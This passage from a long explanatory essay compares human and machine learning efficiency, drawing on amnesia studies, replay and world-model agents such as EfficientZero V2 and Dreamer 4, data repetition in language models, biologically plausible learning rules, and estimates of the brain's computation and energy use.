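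Only Beth, who was injured at birth, had to learn her first language with a damaged hippocampus. The child injured at nine already spoke fluently. But in 2003 Vargha-Khadem's group compared six people injured before their first birthday with five injured between the ages of 6 and 14, and found that both groups had poor memory for events but relatively good knowledge.

Suppose that hippocampal replay lets a child learn as much from one word as she would from ten without it, and that Beth's injury removed the whole benefit. When the researchers tested her at 14, her language experience would have been equivalent to that of an ordinary child of about 17 months, and she would have scored far below the normal range.

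She probably kept some of the benefit, because about half of each hippocampus remained and the neighbouring cortex that feeds it was largely intact. The surviving tissue might still produce ripples, or the cortex might replay experience by itself, but nobody has recorded either in these patients. Later tests suggest that people with developmental amnesia need more repetitions than others to learn new facts, so the hippocampus seems to make learning more efficient.

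Adults with amnesia show a similar division. According to McClelland and colleagues, patients with hippocampal damage are as good as other people at judging whether a new item belongs to a category they have just studied, or whether a string of symbols follows the same artificial grammar as earlier strings. But unlike other people, they show no effect of having seen two unrelated words together once. Their brains can extract a pattern from many examples without keeping a usable record of each one. Grammar is such a pattern, and a child hears millions of examples of it while awake.

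## Repeated and imagined experience in machine learning

Engineers can choose how often a machine replays an experience, which nobody can do for a brain. Some machines need several hundred times less real experience when they go over their data many times or practise on data they generate themselves. This takes more computation, so these machines test how much extra processing of each sample can achieve.

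### Replaying stored experience

Suppose a game-playing agent moves left, scores a point and sees the next screen. The simplest method updates the agent's network once on this event and then discards the event. In experience replay, the agent stores the event and, at each update, learns from a random batch of stored events. Random batches mix old events with new ones, which helps the network keep what it has already learned, as replay may do in the brain.

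The replay ratio is the number of updates per real step. DQN, DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, made one update for every four real steps, a replay ratio of 0.25. Each update used 32 stored events, so DQN used each event about eight times on average. The table shows the effect of changing only this ratio for an agent that takes 100,000 real steps.

| Updates per real step | Total updates | Average uses of each real step |
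|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25,000 | 8 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 32 |
| 8 | 800,000 | 256 |

The last row takes 32 times as much training computation as the first, with no extra play.

Raising the replay ratio eventually stops helping, partly because a network that trains hundreds of times on a few early events can overfit to them. Old events also go out of date. If an agent reaches a winning position early in training and then loses, the stored record makes the position look bad even after the agent has learned to win from it.

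### Practising inside a learned model

In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a world model, a network that takes a situation and an action and predicts the next situation and the reward. The agent can then try out actions in the world model. As it plays better, it collects new real data, which improves the world model.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that learns partly from imagined experience. One network compresses the screen into a list of numbers, and a second predicts how the list will change after each possible move and what reward will follow. Before moving, the agent samples some candidate moves, simulates the results of each, and spends more of its simulations on the promising ones. A third network, which suggests moves, then learns to match the result of this search. In tests with simulated robots, the agent imagines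 32 states before each action, so 100,000 real steps come with 3.2 million imagined ones.

The agent also uses its world model to bring old events up to date. It returns to a stored position, simulates several continuations with its current skill, and estimates the position's value from each one:

value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴV

The r terms are the predicted rewards, V is the estimated value of the state reached after H steps, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average of these estimates replaces the outdated record. An inaccurate world model would make the estimates worse, so the agent relies on the recorded rewards early in training and for recent play.

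### Two hours of Atari

Wang and colleagues tested the agent on 26 Atari games, allowing it 100,000 steps in each. That is slightly under two hours of play, about as much as the human player practiced before setting the comparison scores. DQN had 500 times as much. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human scores 1, the agent's mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. It beat the human on 15 of the 26 games.

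| Game | Human | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400.1 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,774 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,974 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 |

A few very high scores raise the mean. Without Breakout and Demon Attack, it would fall below 2.

The agent started from random parameters, without the human player's earlier knowledge, so matching that player after the same amount of practice is more impressive than it looks. But many of these games reward fast, precise reactions, which are easier for a program than for a person with a joystick. Researchers have also used the same 26 games to compare agents since 2019, so some knowledge of the games has probably influenced the agents' designs, and nobody counts the play used to choose those designs.

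The failures show a limit to what computation can achieve. In Freeway, the player scores only by getting a chicken across a busy road. An agent that never gets across has no reward to replay, and its world model has no example from which to learn that crossing is rewarded. The LessWrong reply to Byrnes notes that in Wang and colleagues' comparison, the human beat every program on nine games, most of which involve rare rewards or a lot of exploration. A person can guess that the goal is to get the chicken across the road. The failure in Freeway isn't inevitable, though, since the original EfficientZero scored 21.8.

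A learned simulator may not be necessary. BBF, which uses a larger network and more replay instead, had a mean human-normalized score of 2.25 and a median of 0.92 on the Atari 100k benchmark.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a harder test because collecting a diamond takes a long series of tasks, such as chopping wood, making tools and digging for iron. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. DreamerV3, an agent described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), was the first to find diamonds without human examples or a planned series of lessons. It had up to 100 million steps of live play, which is about 58 days at Minecraft's normal speed.

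Its successor, Dreamer 4, had no live play at all. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, in three phases:

1. The world model learned to predict the next video frame from the earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The agent learned to copy the recorded players and to predict when they would complete a task.
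3. The agent practised inside the world model. Starting from recorded moments, it chose actions, the world model generated the results, and training made the actions that turned out better than expected more likely.

In 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, but it found diamonds in only 0.7%. An earlier OpenAI program, trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, rarely got beyond making sticks. Dreamer 4's practice inside its world model helped more with the later, harder items than with the early ones.

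Dreamer 4 is still far from human data efficiency. The recordings amount to about 160 days of play at 16 hours a day, and the people in them already knew the game. The agent also received a fixed sequence of tasks leading to the diamond, so it didn't have to work out the long-range plan. Its world model keeps only 9.6 seconds of context, which would make it hard to plan a 20-minute project by imagining it frame by frame.

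Experiments on learning from watching are more encouraging. Hafner and colleagues trained world models on all the video but gave them the players' actions for only part of it. With actions for just 100 hours, the model gained at least 85% of the improvement in accuracy that it got with actions for all the video. So the model learned mostly from watching, and it needed much less data to learn what its controls did. Children also watch people do many things before they try them.

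According to the same LessWrong post, Waymo trains its driving software on billions of simulated miles, and Tesla trains its own in a simulator made from customers' video. Yet both use far more real driving than a teenager does, so a learned simulator isn't enough to make a car learn like a person. The post attributes this gap partly to the small size of the network, which has to fit in the car.

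### Reading the same text again

Language models can also reuse their data. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens, and an identical model for four passes over 44 billion tokens. The second model's loss was only 0.5% higher.

Later passes are worth less. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for the amount of new text that would have the same effect as repeated text:

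equivalent text = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

Training a model on the same text four times is about as effective as training it once on 3.7 times as much text. Ten passes are equivalent to about 7.8 times as much text, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than about 16 times as much. Even that maximum would only reduce the 25,000-fold gap in text between a recent model and a literate adult to about 1,600-fold.

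More computation can help a lot when text is very scarce. With 100 million tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues more than halved the loss by making the network larger and repeating the text. They got the best results with 20 to 60 times the usual number of parameters and passes through the text, which took about 7,000 times as much computation.

Their formula assumes that extra passes never do harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found otherwise by comparing each model that reread its text with models that read new text. They define the value of a repeated token as

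value = (equivalent new text − U) ÷ (total text read − U)

If two passes over a billion tokens work as well as one pass over 1.9 billion, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a new one. In one set of experiments, a token's value on the second pass was between 0.87 and 1.02. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to 0.5 after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for those trained on 300. In about a quarter of the cases that could be checked, a model trained on more than one pass over its text did worse than a model trained on one pass.

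The best number of passes over a fixed amount of text also fell as models grew, from about 15 for a network with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. If this trend continued, a network as large as the brain would gain nothing from rereading a lifetime's words, but the trend depends on the usual training method. Chai and Xiong used the same training settings throughout, and Kim and colleagues had already shown that stronger measures against memorising let larger networks benefit from repeated text.

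Repeating each part of the text several times before moving to the next gave a higher loss than spreading the same repeats throughout training.

### Writing new text from old

A model can also use its training text to generate more. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched a collection of documents for related pairs, such as a research paper and a program that implements it. They trained a model to write the second document of each pair given the first, then used it to write new documents based on the originals. They trained a new model on both the original and the generated documents. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it makes little use of connections between documents.

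In the smaller experiment, Yang and colleagues started with 10 billion tokens of real text and added 75 billion generated ones. They compared three models, each with 3 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens in total. One was trained on the real text 20 times over, another on a mixture of real and generated text, and the third on 200 billion different real tokens.

| Training text | Average accuracy on question-answering tests |
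|---|---|
| 10 billion real tokens, repeated 20 times | 47.7% |
| The same real tokens plus 75 billion generated ones | 50.0% |
| 200 billion different real tokens | 53.2% |

The generated text provided 42% of the gain that 20 times as much real text would give. Test scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data, so 42% of the gain requires less than 42% of the extra text. On that assumption, the generated text was equivalent to having about 3.5 times as much real text. In a larger experiment, it provided 48% of the gain from about ten times as much text, equivalent to having about 3 times as much.

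In the smaller experiment, 15% of the generated documents contained factual errors, compared with 2% of the real ones. The method also needs computation that the matched training totals leave out, to find the pairs, train the writing model and generate the documents.

The LessWrong post describes a 2026 experiment in which Lee and colleagues first trained a model on about 160 million tokens of grid patterns that contained no language. Each pattern changed according to a randomly chosen rule. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from random parameters. It apparently learned to infer hidden rules from what came before, which also helps in predicting text. Practice of this kind gives a model a better starting point, as evolution may have done for people.

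### Which experience to count

Byrnes would count a machine's imagined games as well as its real ones. He accepts that rereading text and using EfficientZero's methods are valuable when data is scarce and computation is plentiful, but he calls them "somewhat off-topic" for comparing people with machines. Others count only real interaction, and by that count EfficientZero V2 is more sample-efficient than a person at most of the games tested.

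Whether to count replayed and imagined samples along with real ones depends on the question. Only real samples matter for how hard data is to collect, because a robot's imagined falls don't damage anything and rereading a book doesn't use up the supply of books. Sample efficiency also counts only real samples, since it concerns the experience a learner receives from the world. All three kinds should be counted when judging how much a learning rule learns from each update, or how much computation the learning takes.

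The argument about the brain's algorithm needs a count of new experience to establish whether there is a gap between people and machines, and a count that includes repeated and imagined experience to show whether extra processing could explain it. The second count should include the brain's own replay, but at the ripple rate found in patients, that would add only about six minutes to a person's two hours of play. EfficientZero V2 learns from far more replayed and imagined play than that. Where the two reach equal scores, the person probably learned more from each pass but also started with a lot of useful knowledge, so the scores can't show how much of the advantage came from a better learning rule.

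The estimate for people could be too low if, as a commenter on the LessWrong post suggested, people run mental simulations unconsciously, perhaps much faster than real time. Byrnes replied that he didn't find this plausible, but gave no reasons there. Recordings of ripples can't settle whether it happens, because simulation could also happen elsewhere in the brain.

Known algorithms can match human data efficiency in some narrow domains when only real samples are counted. The best evidence comes from 15 Atari games, which have simple controls, frequent rewards and real play that is easy to collect. In Minecraft and driving, agents with learned simulators still use much more experience than people. In language, rereading and rewriting text have cut the data needed by a factor of 3 to 16, but the gap between models and people is a factor of thousands.

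In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years, and attributes most of the progress to more and better data. This may be true of commercial language models, but not of Atari, where the amount of play a system needed to match a person fell from weeks to hours between 2015 and 2024. Developers may also have less reason to use learned simulators for language models. For example, a model practising programming can run its code on a real computer, which is more accurate than a learned simulator and often cheaper.

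## How the brain might learn: learning rules and built-in goals

The data gap is evidence about the brain's learning algorithm only to the extent that other explanations can be ruled out. More convincing, direct evidence would be a learning rule, observed in real brains, that needs fewer samples than backpropagation when both train the same network on the same data. Neuroscientists have found synapses that change after a single event, and signals that resemble the ones backpropagation computes. But nobody has shown that a brain's learning rule needs less data than backpropagation on a task as large as recognising photographs or predicting text.

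### Credit assignment

When a network makes a mistake, its learning rule has to determine which connections to change and in which direction. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* calls this the credit assignment problem, and notes that deep learning researchers have a solution while neuroscientists do not. The problem is easy for connections in the last layer, because they act directly on the output. It is harder for earlier connections, because their effect depends on every connection after them.

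Suppose a unit in the middle of a network, H, feeds a "cat" output with strength 0.8 and a "dog" output with strength −0.5. The network sees a cat, but its cat output is 0.3 too low and its dog output is 0.2 too high. Backpropagation multiplies the correction each output needs by the strength of the connection leading to it, and adds the results:

0.8 × 0.3 + (−0.5) × (−0.2) = 0.34

The total is positive, so H should have been more active. Each connection into H changes in proportion to 0.34 times the activity of the sending unit. (The full formula also includes the slope of H's response.) The same calculation, starting from H's 0.34, gives the corrections for the previous layer. One backward sweep therefore finds a separate correction for every parameter.

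A brain probably can't do this literally. H would have to use the numbers 0.8 and −0.5, which are the strengths of synapses on other cells. According to *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry*, sending errors back accurately would require an equally strong synapse from neuron B to neuron A for each synapse from A to B, and brains don't show this pattern. *Grand Challenge at the Frontiers of Synaptic Neuroscience* adds that information presumably can't travel backwards across a synapse, and that a brain keeps working while it learns. Backpropagation has separate phases and must store each unit's activity until the error arrives.

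Some of these problems are less serious than they look. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) sent the errors back through fixed random connections, and their networks still learned. If H's feedback strengths were 0.3 and −0.6, for example, its correction would be 0.21 instead of 0.34, still in the right direction. Random feedback with the wrong signs changes H in the wrong direction at first, but training gradually aligns the forward connections with the feedback.

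Learning with random feedback works poorly in deep networks, though. When Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested it on ImageNet in 2018, their network named fewer than a fifth of the photographs correctly in five guesses, compared with about half for a network trained with backpropagation. *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* explains that feedback connections needn't match the forward ones exactly but should at least have the same signs.

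In 2020 Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed that the brain approximates backpropagation without sending separate error signals. In their account, feedback connections push a neuron's activity towards a better value, and the difference between its activity before and after the push serves as the error. The feedback wiring might not need detailed genetic instructions. *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery* (Michalowski, 2026) describes simulations in which randomly connected units followed simple rules about when connections change and organised themselves into a network that learns.

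### Activity first, synapses second

Predictive coding began in the 1980s and 1990s as a theory of how the cortex processes what the senses deliver. In a predictive coding network, each layer's activity predicts the activity of the next layer. The network has an energy, which is half the sum of the squared prediction errors:

E = ½ Σ (activity of layer k − prediction from layer k−1)²

To train it, researchers fix the input and the correct output and let the activity in between settle to the values that minimize E. They then adjust each connection to reduce the remaining error. The review *Predictive Coding* (2021) notes that these adjustments can be computed from information available at the synapse alone, which makes it plausible that a brain could make them.

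Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that changing neural activity before synapses is an advantage in itself. In what they call prospective configuration, the activity first moves to the pattern it should have after learning, and the synapses then change to preserve that pattern. In backpropagation, the weights change first.

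Their example is a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the sight of the river activates one hidden unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and that all three connections have a strength of 1. Both predictions are then 1, but the sound is actually 0. Backpropagation weakens both the connection to the sound and the shared connection from sight, which lowers the predicted smell too. In predictive coding, the hidden unit's activity first settles at 0.67. The smell prediction is then too low, so learning strengthens the connection to the smell, which makes up for most of the drop caused by weakening the connection from sight.

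| | Predicted sound | Predicted smell |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | 1 |
| Before learning | 1 | 1 |
| After one step of backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one step of predictive coding | 0.64 | 0.92 |

The step sizes are chosen so that both rules lower the predicted sound equally. Song and colleagues measure this kind of interference by target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the actual change in a network's output and the change required to reach the target. A step that moves the output directly toward the target scores 1. In this example, backpropagation scores 0.87 and predictive coding 0.98. In their simulations, backpropagation's alignment fell as networks got deeper, while predictive coding's fell much less.

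Song and colleagues then tested whether better alignment lets networks learn from less data. Predictive coding learned faster than backpropagation when there were few training examples, and when the networks had to update their weights after every example instead of averaging over a batch. It also forgot less when two tasks alternated and did better on three simple reinforcement learning problems. The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each method, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But the image tasks were small, such as sorting pictures of clothing or small photographs into ten categories. Engineers can also easily average over batches, which removes much of backpropagation's disadvantage.

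They also found signs of the same process in people. In an earlier experiment, volunteers learned to push against a force that acted in one direction when the background was blue and in the opposite direction when it was red. After they felt the "blue" force against a red background, their behaviour on blue trials changed, even though they hadn't just seen blue. A small predictive coding network reproduced this because the force reactivated its hidden unit for the blue context. A similar network trained with backpropagation did not, because backpropagation doesn't change the weights leading out of an inactive unit. But more abstract models, in which people infer the context from the feedback, had already explained these results.

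Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, derived formulas for target alignment in linear networks. Predictive coding's advantage was largest in deep, narrow networks that had already been trained. An adult brain has already had plenty of training, but its layers are very wide, so it's unclear how much of this advantage it would have.

### Results on larger tasks

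In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern claims that every biologically plausible learning rule so far has at best roughly matched backpropagation. Song and colleagues' small simulations are exceptions, but the claim fits the results on larger tasks. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a thesis, describes the main challenge as training networks of more than ten layers on datasets such as ImageNet, "let alone" large language models. Its deepest networks had more than 100 layers, but they were trained on simple tasks. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports results close to backpropagation's for networks with 15 hidden layers on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

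*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) describes what appears to be the first predictive coding network trained on full-size ImageNet. The ten-layer network's five best guesses missed the correct category for 13.2% of pictures, compared with 12.2% for the same network trained with backpropagation.

This is a large improvement on the failures of 2018, but it isn't evidence that predictive coding needs less data. The rule has scaled best in the form that most resembles backpropagation. This form only nudges the output slightly towards the correct answer, and as the nudge gets smaller, its weight changes become the same as backpropagation's. Moving the output all or part of the way to the answer is closer to what Song and colleagues did. In Kerjan and colleagues' tests, this did about as well as the nudging method on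 an easy dataset but significantly worse on a shrunken version of ImageNet.

### Synapses that change in one trial

Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that the connection between two neurons strengthens when one repeatedly helps make the other fire. In laboratory versions of this rule, the two neurons usually have to be active within tens of milliseconds of each other, dozens of times. Both requirements make it hard to explain how an animal learns from a single event lasting several seconds.

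In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues found a rule without these limits in the hippocampus. As mice ran laps on a treadmill, they recorded neurons that at first had no preferred place on the track. Sometimes a cell's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs, produced a long electrical event called a plateau potential. After an average of 1.4 laps with such an event, the cell became a place cell. When the researchers triggered the events themselves, this took about five laps.

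The inputs that strengthened were active up to about three seconds before the plateau or two seconds after it. Mice that ran faster during those laps got wider place fields, because they covered more of the track in a few seconds. In slices of brain tissue, pairing an input with a plateau five times roughly tripled the input's strength. Bittner and colleagues called the rule behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity.

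*Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* later confirmed that silent cells gain place fields in a single lap, although the mice had run about 23 laps on average before this happened. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* found that the rule strengthens weak synapses and weakens strong ones, so it can also move an existing place field. In *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)*, a simulated network using such a rule stored memories after one presentation, even though each synapse could have only two strengths.

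This is the best direct evidence that brains can learn from a single sample. But storing an event is different from working out what many events have in common, and language models can also memorise a passage after one exposure. The rule is known mainly from the hippocampus, and Beth, whose hippocampus was damaged at birth, still learned to speak and read. The rule may explain how a person remembers a new route or a striking word, but probably explains little about how a child learns grammar from so few sentences.

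### Teaching signals in dendrites

Dopamine and similar chemicals reach large groups of neurons at once. If the brain relied on one such signal, it would take many trials to determine whether each neuron's activity had helped. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, the neuroscientist Mark Harnett calls this kind of learning effective but inefficient, because all the neurons and synapses basically get the same signal. Backpropagation is faster because it gives each unit its own signal.

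His group looked for individual signals in mice (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*). Researchers normally don't know which neurons need to become more active for an animal to improve, so the team chose eight to ten neurons in the cortex and connected them to a display. More activity in one half of these neurons turned a striped pattern towards a target angle, and more activity in the other half turned it away. The mouse received a sugary reward when the pattern reached the target. Six mice learned the task, which took them about a week, according to the McGovern Institute.

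The researchers measured whether the signal in each neuron's distant dendrites was stronger or weaker than its cell body's activity would predict. As the pattern approached the target, the dendrites of the helpful neurons were relatively active and those of the unhelpful neurons were relatively quiet. As it moved away, this reversed. Using light to activate cells that inhibit the dendrites eliminated the opposing signals in the two groups and disrupted learning.

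A brain thus seems able to give neighbouring neurons different corrections, which many neuroscientists had doubted. It is still unclear whether these are teaching signals. They could be part of the mouse's processing at that moment, in which case inhibiting the dendrites might have disrupted the task in some way other than by blocking learning. The signals also tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, while backpropagation uses the error itself. If they are teaching signals, the brain solves credit assignment in a way that resembles backpropagation, which suggests that it does so about as well as backpropagation rather than better.

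Dendrites might also protect old learning. Infobae's *El hallazgo que cambia la forma de entender cómo las neuronas almacenan* (2026) reports a study in which mice searched for water in a virtual environment. When the researchers moved the reward, the cell bodies of place cells adapted immediately, but some dendrites kept their earlier patterns. One neuron could therefore hold both old and new information, so new learning would interfere less with what the animal already knew.

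### Hinton's trade-off

Hinton's remark that GPT-4 may have a better learning algorithm than the brain fits with his view that brains are short of experience while models are short of connections. A brain can therefore use connections wastefully if that helps it learn more from each event, whereas a model needs a learning rule that stores a lot of knowledge in each parameter.

Researchers could test Hinton's account by training the same networks with backpropagation and with a brain-like rule, while varying network size and the number of examples. The account predicts a crossover, in which the brain-like rule does better when examples are scarce and backpropagation does better when connections are scarce. Results for predictive coding look a little like this, since it beat backpropagation in small simulations with few examples and did slightly worse on ImageNet. But those experiments also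 differed in their networks, images and training methods, so they don't establish a crossover.

Hinton's account would be in doubt if backpropagation could learn well from little data in a very large network. The networks that Kim and colleagues and Q Labs trained on small amounts of text are steps in that direction, with 5-fold to 13-fold savings in data. If the savings kept growing with network size, the brain wouldn't need a different learning rule, only many connections and a way to avoid memorising. A rule that saved data and stored knowledge as compactly as backpropagation would also count against Hinton's account, because there would be no trade-off between the two.

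### Marblestone's built-in goals

Adam Marblestone thinks the important difference lies in what the brain learns to do, not in how it changes its synapses. Machine learning researchers usually prefer a simple loss, such as the error in predicting the next token. Marblestone proposed in 2016 that the brain has many losses. In an interview with Patel in late 2025, he suggested that these losses evolved and that they work like a curriculum, teaching a child each skill when it is most useful for learning the next.

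A simple built-in goal can replace a lot of labelled data. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman gave a computer program the built-in goal of finding "movers", meaning things that touch a still object and set it moving. Movers in ordinary videos are mostly hands, so the program could collect its own examples of hands and learn to recognise them without labels. Since people usually look at an object as they reach for it, the program could then use hands to learn where people were looking. Such a goal takes much less information to specify than a detailed picture of a hand, so it would fit in the genome much more easily.

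Some biological evidence supports the idea. Atlases of the mouse brain published in 2023 found more kinds of neuron in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which control drives such as hunger and fear, than in the cortex. We would expect this if evolution had designed goals in much of their detail and left the cortex to learn. The brain's reward and alerting signals are also more varied than researchers thought. SciTechDaily's *Researchers Map the Brain’s Mysterious “Blue Place” and Discover a Record-Breaking Neuron* describes a study of the mouse neurons that release norepinephrine, a chemical involved in attention and learning. One group projects mainly to the cortex and forebrain, and became active when mice changed their choices after a bad outcome. Another projects to the brainstem and spinal cord, and affects whether a mouse engages with a task.

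None of this measures how much data built-in goals save, and the closest evidence comes from machines. Aw and colleagues' network learned motion and depth far better from a child's video when they changed only the prediction task, and the choice of objective also made a large difference in the BabyLM competition. A direct test would train two copies of a network on the same recordings of childhood and give one of them a few short, built-in goals based on what infants attend to. If Marblestone is right, that copy would need many times less data, and the saving would extend to skills the goals don't cover. His view would lose support if the goals gave only a fixed head start, or if a single general objective did as well.

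People's ability to learn programming or chess is harder for him to explain, because evolution can't have supplied a goal for either. He could reply that curiosity and the desire for other people's approval are general enough to cover both. The mice in Harnett's laboratory learned an arbitrary task that none of their ancestors had faced, and they did it to get sugar, a built-in reward.

If Marblestone is right, the argument from the data gap reaches a true conclusion in one sense, since the objective is part of the algorithm. But the brain's learning rule could then be quite ordinary, and engineers looking for a replacement for backpropagation would be working on the wrong part of the algorithm. Lee and DiCarlo found that even crude learning rules predict how adults learn new objects, given good enough visual features, which is at least consistent with this view.

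### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Byrnes agrees with Marblestone that built-in rewards are important, but he also expects the brain to use a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has discovered yet. He expects this partly because the brain is so unlike a language model. The brain keeps learning throughout life, its cortical circuits look nothing like the layers of a transformer, and it has no "true" imitative learning. In pretraining, a language model is trained to output the same token it is shown, whereas a child who hears "cup" still has to find the tongue and lip movements that make the sound.

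There is good evidence that animals use models of the world to choose actions. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for food, then made the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness away from the lever. Back at the lever, the rats pressed less, even though pressing had never led to anything bad. A model-free agent such as DQN would have kept pressing until it experienced the worse result. But known model-based agents can also adjust without that experience, so the experiment doesn't show that the brain uses a new method.

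One candidate for the missing part is planning at several timescales. A person who decides to go shopping doesn't plan each step of the walk, while most machines with learned simulators predict one small action after another. An opponent of Byrnes agrees that some ideas of this sort are missing, but expects them to resemble today's methods more than Byrnes does.

Byrnes's position is hard to refute, because a better algorithm could exist even if every known one fails. The clearest support would be an agent that started from random parameters and learned several skills from about as much experience as a child gets, using a network no larger than those that fail today. The clearest evidence against it would be an existing method, such as EfficientZero V2's, reaching human efficiency at driving or language just by using a larger network. If recordings from the cortex showed that dendritic teaching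 signals work much like backpropagation across many tasks and brain areas, whatever Byrnes thinks is missing would have to lie in how the brain plans and sets goals, not in how it corrects its synapses.

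## Computation, energy and the case for algorithms over hardware

A learner is compute-efficient if it needs few arithmetic operations, and it can be sample-efficient without being compute-efficient. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a network with ten times the parameters reaches the same loss with 3.5 times less text, but training it takes about three times as many operations. So the fact that people need less data than machines doesn't show that they need less computation. If people use much more computation per word, the brain's advantage might lie in its hardware.

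### A lifetime of computation

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating how many operations a second a computer would need to do what a brain does. The estimate he finds most plausible is based on synapses. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receives 0.1 to 1 pulses a second, and imitating the effect of one pulse might take 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

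Carlsmith thinks that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is below 10%. Both figures are for a computer with the right software, which nobody has. According to Epoch AI, the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated in 1999 that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, and used this to predict human-level machines in 2029.

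At 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, a lifetime's learning for a 32-year-old, who has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, takes 10²² to 10²⁶ operations, with 10²⁴ as the central estimate. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Patel's guess for a frontier model, 5 trillion parameters and up to 100 trillion tokens, gives up to 3 × 10²⁷. That is probably too high, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.

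| Model | Text, relative to a literate 20-year-old's | Computation, relative to a lifetime at 10¹³ a second | At 10¹⁵ | At 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 570 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 29,000 | 3,800 | 38 | 0.4 |
| Patel's frontier model | 190,000 | 300,000 | 3,000 | 30 |

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, about 570 times as many words as a person encounters. The ratio would be about 940 if it had trained on its full half-trillion-token collection. By the central estimate of the brain's computation, GPT-3 used only a third as much as a person. Llama 3.1 used thousands of times more computation than a person by the low estimate for the brain, but less by the high estimate. None of these comparisons is between learners of equal ability, since each model knows far more facts than a person but lacks some skills that people have.

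### Energy

A brain runs on about 20 watts, a figure much better established than its number of operations. Over 10⁹ seconds it uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1's largest model took 30.8 million chip-hours on chips rated at 700 watts, or about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours before cooling. That is about 3,900 times as much as the brain uses.

A learner can save energy by doing fewer operations or by using less energy for each one. Only the first kind of saving could come from a better algorithm. The table splits the brain's 3,900-fold advantage into these two parts.

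| Brain's operations a second | Saving from fewer operations | Saving from cheaper operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3,800 | 1 |
| 10¹⁵ | 38 | 100 |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.4 | 10,000 |

The first row supports the view that the brain has a better algorithm, and the last row supports the view that it has better hardware. Both are consistent with a brain that runs on 20 watts, so the energy figures can't show which view is right.

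The chips could also be more energy-efficient than they were for Meta. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts current chips at about 10¹³ operations per joule, 20 times what Meta's rated power implies. At that rate, a brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second is only five times as energy-efficient as a chip. Davidson and colleagues also estimate that physics limits ordinary computing to about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. A 20-watt brain could then do at most 6 × 10²⁰ operations a second, close to the 10²¹ that Carlsmith thinks is probably more than enough.

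A developer can also spread the cost of training over many copies of a model, whereas each person has to learn from scratch. Patel argues in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies can therefore profit from very inefficient training. By the figures above, if Llama 3.1 did the work of more than 3,900 people, its training would have used less energy per person replaced than a brain uses in 32 years. Running the model would take additional energy.

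### Computation per word

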